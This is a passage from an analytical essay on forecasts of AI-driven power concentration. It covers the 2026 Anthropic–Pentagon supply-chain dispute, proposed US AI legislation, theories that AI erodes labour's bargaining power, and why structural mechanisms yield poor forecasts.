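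On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The Act is a Cold War law that lets the president direct private companies' production for national defence. Using it would imply that the military needed Claude, whereas calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use.

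Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for some agencies. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formalized the designation under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, so the dispute went to two courts.

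| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military information systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | 26 March: court blocks the measures | 8 April: court leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins | 25 September: the department wins, 2–1 |
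| Latest known position | Government's appeal against the March ruling still open in October | Anthropic's request for a rehearing still pending on 20 November |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which involves an adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that an official, Emil Michael, had written after Hegseth's announcement. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin accepted that the department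 could choose any supplier it liked, but she struck down the ban across federal agencies and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

The judges in Washington gave the department much more latitude. In April they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered necessary and within the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly defends the department,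 arguing that Lin underrated the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. This concern is serious, but it seems a better reason to change suppliers than to forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work.

The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and from contractors' defence work. Anthropic has requested a rehearing, arguing that the September ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are weak evidence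 unless we also know how often the court let such rulings stand.

If power is the ability to get one's way against resistance, the government and Anthropic each had only limited power. The government couldn't make Anthropic change its terms, but Anthropic couldn't impose them on the military, which had other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

The dispute gives Aschenbrenner's mechanism some support, since officials considered AI important enough to threaten a company with emergency powers. But they never carried out that threat, and the government pushed one laboratory out when Aschenbrenner had expected it to draw the laboratories in. It used procurement pressure, and through the ban on contractors it also tried to use other companies' dependence on military work.

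Bremmer and Suleyman can point out that a company defied the most powerful military in the world and stayed in business. By April, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, while the government was still defending the ban in court. Evidently some agencies wanted the best models enough to overlook the dispute. But a federal judge had blocked the measures within a month, and Anthropic had told the California court that restoring them would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic was still subject to state power, since it needed one branch of the state to protect it from another.

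### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

The bills before Congress would give the government a more regular kind of control. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in *Transformer* from December 2026, compares three major proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they go beyond that:

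- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is licensing.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for harm their models unintentionally do to third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

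That last power would bring the government close to commanding AI companies, because officials could restrict what a company trains as well as what it sells. But it would still be a power to slow companies down, whereas Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would drive development forward. A law passed out of fear of AI would support his forecast of greater state control but contradict much of his reasoning for it.

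The draft may also come too late for his deadline. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after signing, so the president would have to sign it by the end of June 2027 for them to apply by the end of 2028.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has moved faster because it needs no new powers. *CBS News* reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed issuing subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry, begun that summer, into possible violations of that law. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

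This is ordinary regulation, and so far only an investigation. Anthropic has warned that it could lead to significant costs and to changes in how the company designs its models. If the commission dictated those changes in detail, it would be exercising a limited form of command under a law that does not mention AI.

### What would count by the end of 2028

Aschenbrenner's forecast window, "27/28", ends on 31 December 2028. A little over two years remain, and no government project of the kind he described is publicly known. The table applies the five kinds of control to outcomes that could still happen. For the rival theory, it uses Bremmer and Suleyman's claim in a strict form, that a leading company can defy its own government and get away with it.

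| Outcome by the end of 2028 | "Government AGI project" | "Companies outgrow states" |
|---|---|---|
| The US government owns a controlling share of a frontier developer, or officials direct what it trains | Hit | Miss |
| Companies choose what to train but need a licence to release it, and they comply | Miss | Miss |
| The government relies on contracts and general laws, and companies obey court orders | Miss | Miss |
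| A frontier developer openly ignores a final court order and suffers no serious penalty | Miss, unless the government also runs a project | Hit |

Both theories fail in the two middle rows, which are the closest to the present situation. A defender of either could object that the test is too strict. Aschenbrenner could say that a very large defence contract is "some form of" project. It would be if it gave officials the final say over training and over who may have access to the model, but the $200 million agreement with Anthropic gave them neither power. Bremmer and Suleyman could say that companies gain power by shaping laws long before anyone breaks one. That is true of many industries, including banking and oil, so it wouldn't show that AI companies had outgrown the state in a way those industries haven't.

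Secrecy makes the forecast hard to test, because Aschenbrenner expected the project to end up in a secure government facility. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, yet most Americans had never heard of it until Hiroshima. A modern version would be harder to hide, since it would need enormous data centres, and hundreds of well-known researchers would have to stop publishing or change jobs. The fair rule is to score the forecast as a miss if there is no good public evidence by the deadline, and to correct the score if documents later show otherwise.

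If Aschenbrenner's forecast fails, what that shows will also depend on how AI develops. He expects the government to act because AI will have become decisive for security. If progress stalls and nobody builds AI that can replace the best researchers by 2028, his date will be wrong, but his claim about governments will remain untested. If such AI arrives in 2027, as the *AI 2027* forecasters now expect, and the laboratories still choose for themselves what to train at the end of 2028, the error will be in the last step of his argument, the inference from what AI can do to what governments will do about it.

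## Workers and owners: the theory that AI ends labour's bargaining power

Aschenbrenner and his opponents disagree about whether governments or companies will control the most capable AI. Several recent writers think most people could lose influence either way, because neither a government nor a company would need their work. Workers can bargain because their employer loses money when they strike or resign. Citizens have similar leverage over the state because it needs them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

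Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, all start from this dependence. Put together, their arguments form a chain:

1. AI and robots become able to do nearly all work more cheaply than people.
2. Income moves from wages to the owners of capital, which includes data centres and factories as well as money.
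3. States get their revenue from AI companies and other owners, and run their offices and armies with machines, so they stop depending on citizens.
4. Citizens lose political influence because they can no longer withhold anything the state needs.

Trammell and Patel accept the first two steps but think democracy could survive them.

### Where the three accounts differ

Drago and Laine describe the first step in most detail. They expect large white-collar companies to automate from the bottom up, which they call pyramid replacement. A company that gets a cheap AI system for junior work will first hire fewer graduates, because that is easier than firing people. Better systems then end entry-level hiring, and a recession gives managers a reason to lay off the juniors who remain. The process reaches middle managers next and finally most executives. Drago and Laine admit that regulation, unions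 or sceptical managers could slow this down.

They named the later steps after the resource curse, the idea that governments with large incomes from oil or minerals neglect their people. They think governments and companies that get their income from AI would have the same incentive. They don't think this is inevitable, and they want developers to build technology that keeps people economically useful.

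Kulveit and colleagues make the broadest claim. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human work and decisions. AI could replace people in all three at once, and losing influence in one would weaken people's influence in the others. For instance, if a government taxed AI profits and shared them out, people's income would depend entirely on politics, where their influence would also be shrinking. Eventually even owners and rulers could lose control, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

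Trammell and Patel write mainly about inequality. They predict that, without heavy taxes on capital, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when full automation arrives or their heirs, especially those who save most.

| | Drago and Laine | Kulveit and colleagues | Trammell and Patel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gains** | States, AI companies and owners of land, energy and chips | Eventually, perhaps no human group | The richest families, if they keep saving |
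| **Democracy** | Gives way to authoritarianism unless people change the incentives | Keeps its forms but loses its hold on the state | Can survive if people take care to preserve it |
| **Main remedy** | Technology that keeps people useful, and stronger institutions | Limits on AI's influence, and more human control | A high, progressive tax on capital across many countries |
| **Date** | None, though they call the threat to white-collar work immediate | None | None |

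### The number that decides who gets the income

When owners accumulate more capital, their share of income does not automatically rise. If they keep buying hammers without more workers to use them, each hammer earns less and the workers earn more. Trammell and Patel think this has usually kept inequality from compounding.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how readily companies can replace workers with equipment. In an example from Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment. If companies respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, σ is about 2. If they can hardly change that ratio, σ is close to zero.

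Suppose σ stays constant, and call capital *K* and labour *L*. When *K*/*L* grows by a factor *g*, the ratio of capital's share of income to labour's changes by a factor of

*g*^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose capital starts with 40 percent of income and labour with 60, a ratio of 0.667, and capital per worker then grows eightfold. If σ is 1.5, the exponent is 1/3, so the ratio doubles to 1.333 and capital's share rises to about 57 percent. The last column of the table assumes that employers compete for workers and pay them what an extra worker adds to output.

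| σ | Exponent | Capital's share afterwards | Wages afterwards, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1/4 | 28% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 57% | 2.0 |

The same investment boom can therefore move income towards owners if σ is above 1, or towards workers if it is below 1. Wages roughly double or better in all three cases, so a falling labour share doesn't have to make workers poorer. Wages could fall if machines took over workers' tasks directly, which would change the technology as well as the amount of capital. Drago and Laine cite a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as automation spreads to all tasks. In a variant where some tasks can't be automated, wages drop sharply and then recover.

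The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that σ had long been above 1. Most other economists disagree. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found good evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They accept this about the past but expect σ to rise above 1 once robots can build and run other robots. That is reasonable, but their forecast rests on a value of σ that nobody has yet observed, and we can't work out from past estimates when σ will change.

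Even a high σ would raise capital's share slowly. With σ at 1.5, the share would reach 90 percent only after capital per worker had grown about 2,460-fold. That would take around 260 years at 3 percent growth a year, or 30 years at 30 percent.

Albrecht, an economist, finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income but thinks Trammell and Patel jump from there to a share of 100 percent. For labour's share to fall to zero, either machines must substitute perfectly for people in every task, or capital must keep growing faster than labour forever. The second condition requires the return on capital to stay above what savers demand, however much capital there is.

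Extending the example shows how demanding that is. If σ stays at 1.5 and capital is worth three years of output, an extra dollar of capital yields about 13 cents a year (0.4 ÷ 3). As capital accumulates, the yield falls towards a floor of about 2 cents (0.4³ ÷ 3). Savers might want 9 cents, 4 for waiting and 5 to replace equipment that wears out. They would then stop adding capital when capital's share of income reached about 49 percent. For accumulation to continue forever, technology would have to make capital more than four times as productive.

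Albrecht adds that fast progress makes old equipment obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite a finding that GPUs lose 30 percent of their value a year. If all capital lost value that fast, it would have to become about sixteen times as productive. Robots that build robots might achieve that. But Albrecht is right that there is a wide range of outcomes between today's economy and one in which labour earns nothing, and the world could stay within that range for a long time.

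### Who would own the machines

The effect on ordinary people also depends on how many of them own capital. Trammell and Patel use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital gained equally, income inequality would rise to about the level of wealth inequality.

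They think the outcome would be worse than that, because the richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares and the poorest half own 1 percent. Homes make up about half of the wealth of those poorer households, and an ordinary house in Kansas City isn't useful for running a robot factory.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, accepts that power could concentrate in this way but argues that some people would probably keep it. If wages disappear, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. A few dozen people lead the dominant countries and AI companies, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. The notes estimate that scenarios where AI systems do what their users want but all humans still lose power are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration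 of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

An author of *Gradual Disempowerment* argued the opposite in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, predicting that the human share of capital will shrink towards zero. The author's reasoning is that rapid change creates new kinds of capital that people find hard to value, and AI systems would know more about them than human investors do. This could certainly happen to careless investors, but it is harder to see why it would happen to everyone who owns a broad index fund, unless AI systems can hold property themselves or the most valuable companies never sell shares to the public. Trammell and Patel expect more companies to stay private. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has already risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

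*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios share the assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. But chip factories and data centres need courts, power grids and paying customers. If AI damaged those badly enough, it could slow its own development.

### What oil states can tell us

No country has ever run without workers, but some governments get much of their money from oil and little from taxing their people. These rentier states are Drago and Laine's main evidence for the political half of the theory.

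There is good evidence that oil and dictatorship are correlated. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. *The Intelligence Curse* also cites a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

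Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the resource curse in 2011. They argued that comparing oil states with other states confuses the effect of oil with older differences between them. Saudi Arabia, for instance, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. So they followed countries through time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and asked whether each became more authoritarian as it relied more on oil and minerals. In general they found that it did not, and many of their results suggested that countries became slightly less authoritarian.

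Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long period covered by Haber and Menaldo's data hid a change. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments took over the industry. They reanalysed the data and found that, since the takeovers, oil had made dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

Oil money seems to help existing dictators stay in power, but there is much less evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. This evidence supports a narrower theory than Drago and Laine need. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, an old democracy, and the narrower theory is a better guide to what AI revenue might do for the Chinese Communist Party than to what it might do to Congress.

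Norway is the best-known exception. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil in 1969. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and spending 3 percent of that a year would provide about $9,000 per person. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who doubts how far other countries can copy this. Norway is also an incomplete test of their theory because its government still needs its people, most of whom work outside the oil industry and pay high taxes.

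Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a more useful comparison, because both were poor autocracies in 1970 and later each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan had faced a serious rebellion in the province of Dhofar and spent money on his people partly to prevent another.

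So rulers with similar revenue treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine answer that a dictator with advanced AI could detect plots early and put down uprisings with drones, so he would have no reason to buy off the population. Beraja and colleagues' study of facial recognition in China gives this some support, at least for local protests. But this is a different argument, in which citizens lose their influence because the state can repress them, not because of where its revenue comes from.

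Drago and Laine propose a way to check the revenue part of the theory. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022. They suggest watching for tax systems that look more like those of Norway, where oil provides about 30 percent of revenue, or Saudi Arabia, where it provides 75 percent. But Norway is their own example of a country that escaped the resource curse, so a rising share would show only that a government was able to ignore its citizens, not that it was doing so. AI companies are also far from providing that much revenue. The US government collects more than $5 trillion a year, and OpenAI's entire annualised revenue would cover about 1 percent of that. OpenAI also makes losses, so it has little profit to tax.

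### Whether votes still count without work

Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier while democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to limit taxes on earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

But the owners could move their capital more easily. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises taxes she puts all her new investment in the other. At a return of 5 percent a year, it takes about eight years until the low-tax country has twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one. At 100 percent a year, which Trammell and Patel consider in a fully automated economy, it takes about seven months. So they think a capital tax would need many countries to co-operate, and they are not optimistic about it.

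Albrecht has a different worry, that as long as production needs workers, taxing capital discourages investment and so leaves each worker with less equipment and lower wages. Trammell and Patel say that they are describing a world after full automation and make no claim about when it will come. Their tax could be right for that world and still hurt workers if a government introduced it too early.

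Trammell and Patel also question the link between economic and political power. People can have a say because production needs them, or because they could do great damage if ignored. Trammell and Patel think AI might give many more people the second kind of power, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. A *Gradual Disempowerment* author replied in a comment on their essay that such weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If the weapons did work as a threat, a large free population would be a danger that the state had strong reason to control. This seems a convincing reply to the idea that democracy could rest on the threat of violence.

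Elections are harder to dismiss. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly don't work, yet politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions. People seem to keep their political influence after they retire, whereas a simple version of the theory predicts that they would lose it. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly answer that the officials who count pensioners' votes and the soldiers who abide by the result are still people, and that AI may replace them too.

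*The Intelligence Curse* argues more broadly that technology shapes government over the long run. In one of its examples, scarce bronze weapons supported small warrior elites, while cheap iron armed whole populations and spread power. This is almost exactly Orwell's rule about expensive and cheap weapons, which predicted poorly after 1945. Drago and Laine are more cautious than Orwell, though, and say cultures and institutions can resist an incentive for a long time.

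One suggestion in the critical notes on Kulveit's paper is to wait, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. That would be good advice if people's ability to respond stayed the same, but according to the theory, the voters and workers who would have to demand a response are losing influence as the problem grows.

### Jobs and wages in 2026

American workers' share of income is at a record low. It fell from 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), then to 52.8 percent in the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). These figures cover only nonfarm businesses, and Trammell and Patel note that capital's share of the whole economy is lower and has changed less.

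Most of the fall in labour's share happened before generative AI existed. The share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so at least nine of the roughly thirteen points of decline came before then. Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Productivity has also been growing surprisingly fast, but those gains predate AI, according to economist Gregory Daco in Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026).

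The decline in labour's share is hard to reconcile with the standard view that σ is below 1, because the share should then have risen as capital per worker grew. Either the estimates of σ are too low or something else pushed the share down. Economists have suggested cheap imports, weaker unions and companies with more power over prices.

The same period is a rough test of the link from income to politics. Union membership fell from nearly a third of American workers to about a tenth, as the theory would suggest. But government social spending rose from roughly 7 percent of GDP in 1960 to around 20 percent, so voters gained a lot from the state even as workers lost ground to owners in the market.

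The evidence on young workers points more directly to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of Americans up to June 2026 and found no sign of economy-wide job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

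This fits the first stage of pyramid replacement, which Drago and Laine described four months before the first version of the study came out. Google economists blamed higher interest rates instead, according to Fortune (2026). But the Federal Reserve cut rates between September 2024 and December 2025, and the gap has kept widening since August 2025. Interest rates are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though hiring can take time to recover after rate cuts.

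Other researchers have since found similar effects, starting in 2022, on young people's hiring in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, according to a review by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. ChatGPT came out in November of that year, so any drop in hiring before then probably had another cause.

These findings also depend on how researchers measure exposure to AI. Many of these studies match employment records to an exposure score for each occupation, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. Such a score often reflects what AI could do in an occupation, which may differ from what employers have used it for.

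This evidence cannot yet settle a theory about AI that makes human work unnecessary. Trammell and Patel point out that AI could raise labour's share of income while production still needs people for something important, because demand for whatever only people can do would soar. Labour's share could therefore rise for years and then collapse. A rise in the near future would not refute them, and a further fall might only continue a trend that began in 2001.

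Drago and Laine predict an order of events, so their theory will soon be easier to check. If AI is replacing workers from the bottom up, the gap should spread from people in their early twenties to more experienced staff in the same occupations. If the gap stays confined to beginners for many years while AI keeps improving, then AI has probably changed how careers start without making experienced workers dispensable.

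## Why sound mechanisms gave poor forecasts

Most of the mechanisms in the seven cases are real. Companies grow too complicated for their owners to run, computers can do much of what middle managers did, and training a leading AI model costs more than most companies can afford. The forecasts built on these mechanisms have done much worse. The table lists one forecast from each case. The forecast for technological determinism comes from Orwell's essay on the atomic bomb, because Lynn White was explaining the past.

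| Forecast | Direction | Actor | Form | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham, 1941: managers replace capitalists | Mixed | Mixed | Wrong | Wrong |
| Orwell, 1945: the bomb entrenches a few great states | Mixed | Right | Mixed | Wrong |
| Leavitt and Whisler, 1958: computers return power to top managers | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Right |
| Musk, 2018: Google leaves every other AI developer behind | Open | Wrong | Never stated | Never stated |
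| Lee, 2018: China and America pull away, and China leads by 2023 | Right | Wrong | Mixed | Wrong |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: the US government takes charge of AI | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Drago and Laine, 2025: AI ends workers' bargaining power | Open | Open | Open | Never stated |

Some of these marks are debatable. Leavitt and Whisler are marked "right" on timing because decisions moved upwards in some large companies from the late 1980s, but their forecast covered a whole decade, and nobody has shown that computers caused the change.

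None of the seven got the direction plainly wrong, but three of the four timing claims we can check have failed. This is partly because direction is easier to guess. Power either concentrates or spreads, so a guess about direction is right about half the time, while a guess among five possible winners is right only one time in five. The theorists' better record on direction is therefore weak evidence that they understood it better.

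### Triggers and opposing forces

Elster holds that mechanisms explain without predicting because they often come in opposed pairs. In *A plea for mechanisms* he borrows an example from the psychiatrist George Vaillant, who suggested that for every child who becomes an alcoholic in response to an alcoholic home, another may avoid drink in response to the same home. The two mechanisms are copying the parents and doing the opposite. We can guess which one was at work when we meet the adult, but we couldn't have predicted it from the home alone.

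Persson (2012), in *Mechanistic explanation in social contexts*, separates two kinds of ignorance in Elster's account:

- **We don't know what will trigger the mechanism.** An animal that notices a predator sometimes runs and sometimes ignores it.
- **We don't know which of two effects will be larger.** Training makes swimmers more skilful, which lowers their risk of drowning, but also more confident, which raises it.

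The gas distributor that Pinsonneault and Kraemer studied is an example of the first kind. Its software could have replaced managers years before deregulation gave executives a reason to use it that way. The second kind is even more common in theories about AI. Musk saw how much a leading model would cost and expected Google to win. Luke Sernau, the Google engineer who wrote the "no moat" memo, saw how cheaply volunteers could adapt a free model and expected open source to win. Both effects were real, and together they produced three or four leaders and many cheaper followers. Economists who disagree over whether σ is above or below 1 are also disagreeing about which of two effects is larger.

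Persson thinks Elster's definition of a mechanism goes wrong when researchers learn more. Persson reports in *The Best Swimmers Drown* that Swedish lifesavers blamed some drownings on men who had once swum 2,000 metres in a warm pool and assumed they could do the same in a cold lake. Suppose further research confirmed this and let us predict which swimmers would overestimate their skill. The outcome would no longer be indeterminate, so by Elster's definition the explanation would no longer be a mechanism. It wouldn't be a general law either, because it might hold only for certain men in certain lakes. Elster recognises only those two kinds of explanation, so we would know more about drowning but be able to explain less, which is absurd.

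This is a good objection, and it makes prediction look less hopeless than Elster suggests. The uncertainty comes from what we don't yet know about a particular setting, and research can reduce it. Pinsonneault and Kraemer reduced it for computers by finding that their effect on middle managers depended largely on who controlled the computing. But local findings may not apply elsewhere. Persson cites a study in which a model that linked inflation to the money supply fitted prices in Sri Lanka but failed completely in South Korea. Theorists of advanced AI have a harder problem because no earlier economy could run without workers, so they have no local knowledge to collect.

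### Why dates are so hard to predict

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how a tiny difference between two crowds can produce very different results. In his example, each of 100 potential rioters has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he or she joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, the next a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99.

The person with threshold 0 throws a stone. The person with threshold 1 joins once one person is rioting, the person with threshold 2 joins once two are, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still throw a stone, but nobody else would be willing to join a single rioter, so the riot would end with one participant.

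The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, and the two crowds would appear equally angry in a survey. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that a riot reaches everyone only if, for every number *L* from 0 to 99, more than *L* people have thresholds of *L* or less. In their extreme case, everyone has a threshold of 1. They are all almost ready to riot, but no riot starts because nobody will go first.

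A forecaster who knew every threshold could still predict both riots. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) explains why nobody knows the thresholds in politics. People who dislike their government often pretend to support it, because open opposition is risky while the opposition is small. Pretending is also unpleasant, and more so the more they hate the government. Each person therefore switches sides at a different level of visible opposition, and keeps that level hidden. The government looks secure to everyone, including its enemies, until a minor event brings a few people into the open and their example brings out others.

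Kuran gives examples of revolutions that took people by surprise. In Switzerland in early 1917, Lenin said that people his age would be dead before the revolution came to Russia. Three days before the Tsar fell, the British ambassador reported "some disorders" but "nothing serious". In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who replaced him, had privately doubted that the revolution would succeed. In December 1978 his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April.

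Kuran's article came out in April 1989, about seven months before the Berlin Wall opened. In *Now out of Never* (1991) he applied the theory to the collapse of communism in eastern Europe and predicted that revolutions would keep surprising the world. For that article he had a question added to a survey of East Germans in early 1990, and 76 percent said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

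Events look less uncertain in hindsight than they were at the time. Kuran points out that a revolution exposes grievances people had concealed, which makes it as easy to explain afterwards as feudalism was for Lynn White. In *Thinking Historically about the Future*, the historian Gilman gives an example of people turning such explanations into forecasts. American modernisation theorists of the 1950s and 1960s identified forces that seemed to have made the West modern, and assumed that the same forces would lead to the same outcome in every other country. They underestimated how far the Western outcome had also depended on particular decisions and on luck.

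Macy and Evtushenko found that Granovetter's result depends on an unrealistic assumption. His rioters always join at exactly their threshold and never a moment earlier or later. In the revised model, a person with threshold *T* riots with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(0.2(*T* − *L*)))

where *L* is the percentage of the crowd already rioting. Someone with a threshold of 25 has an even chance of rioting when *L* is 25, and about a 12 percent chance when it is 15. One missing person now matters much less. If a single person is rioting in Granovetter's altered crowd, each of the two people with threshold 2 has a 45 percent chance of joining at the next step, so there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one of them will.

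They then simulated crowds of 100 whose thresholds averaged 25 with a standard deviation of 12.2. With fixed thresholds, almost everyone rioted in about a quarter of the crowds, and hardly anyone did in the rest. With a little randomness, every crowd was rioting in full within 25 steps. The randomness made individuals less predictable but the final outcome much more predictable. At first, though, the crowds differed slightly more than they had with fixed thresholds, because rioting spread sooner in some than in others.

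Randomness did little to make groups of ten more predictable, because chance differences in membership are larger in small groups and fewer people can act out of turn. This is another reason to trust forecasts about millions of workers more than forecasts about half a dozen AI laboratories. Randomness also made outcomes less predictable in crowds with far too few people willing to start. These crowds reliably stayed quiet when thresholds were fixed, but with randomness some rioted because a few people happened to act early, and nobody could have predicted which ones. These results come from simulations, and no one has measured the thresholds of a real population, but they suggest that Granovetter's example exaggerates how fragile large movements are.

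Markets with increasing returns are hard to forecast for a related reason. In Arthur's model, the choices of a few early customers determine which technology takes over, and the date of the takeover varies almost as much as the winner.

### Why detailed stories convince

Each added detail that might turn out false makes a forecast less probable, but often makes it more convincing. The probability that A and B both happen can't exceed the probability of A alone, which Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call the conjunction rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*.

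They tested it in 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations in 1983. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together.

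A suspension of relations that follows an invasion is still a suspension, so the two together can't be more likely than a suspension alone. The analysts probably found it hard to imagine relations breaking down for no particular reason, and the invasion gave them a reason. Each group saw only one version, so the error did not come from reading "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". Tversky and Kahneman found the same error among lay people and experts.

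A structural theory is especially likely to benefit from this error, because its mechanism is a series of steps in which each gives a reason for the next. Suppose a theory has five steps, and its author gives each an 80 percent chance if the previous ones hold. The chance that all five hold is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Now suppose the author also names the company that will win, with a 40 percent chance of being right, and then a date, with a 30 percent chance:

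0.33 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.04

A reader who accepted every step as likely should still give the whole forecast only a 4 percent chance.

Multiplying probabilities can also make an outcome look too unlikely. In August 2015 the election analyst Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him about a 50 percent chance at each, or 2 percent overall. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later said he had been wrong to treat the stages as independent, since a candidate who survives the early ones is probably stronger than people thought and more likely to survive the rest.

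The size of this mistake is easy to illustrate. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress will be fast, in which case each of the five steps has a 96 percent chance, and an even chance that it will be slow, in which case each has 64 percent. Averaged over the two, each step still has an 80 percent chance. But the chance of all five is now

½ × (0.96⁵ + 0.64⁵) ≈ 0.46

or 46 percent instead of 33. An author can avoid the problem by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, but people easily forget to do so.

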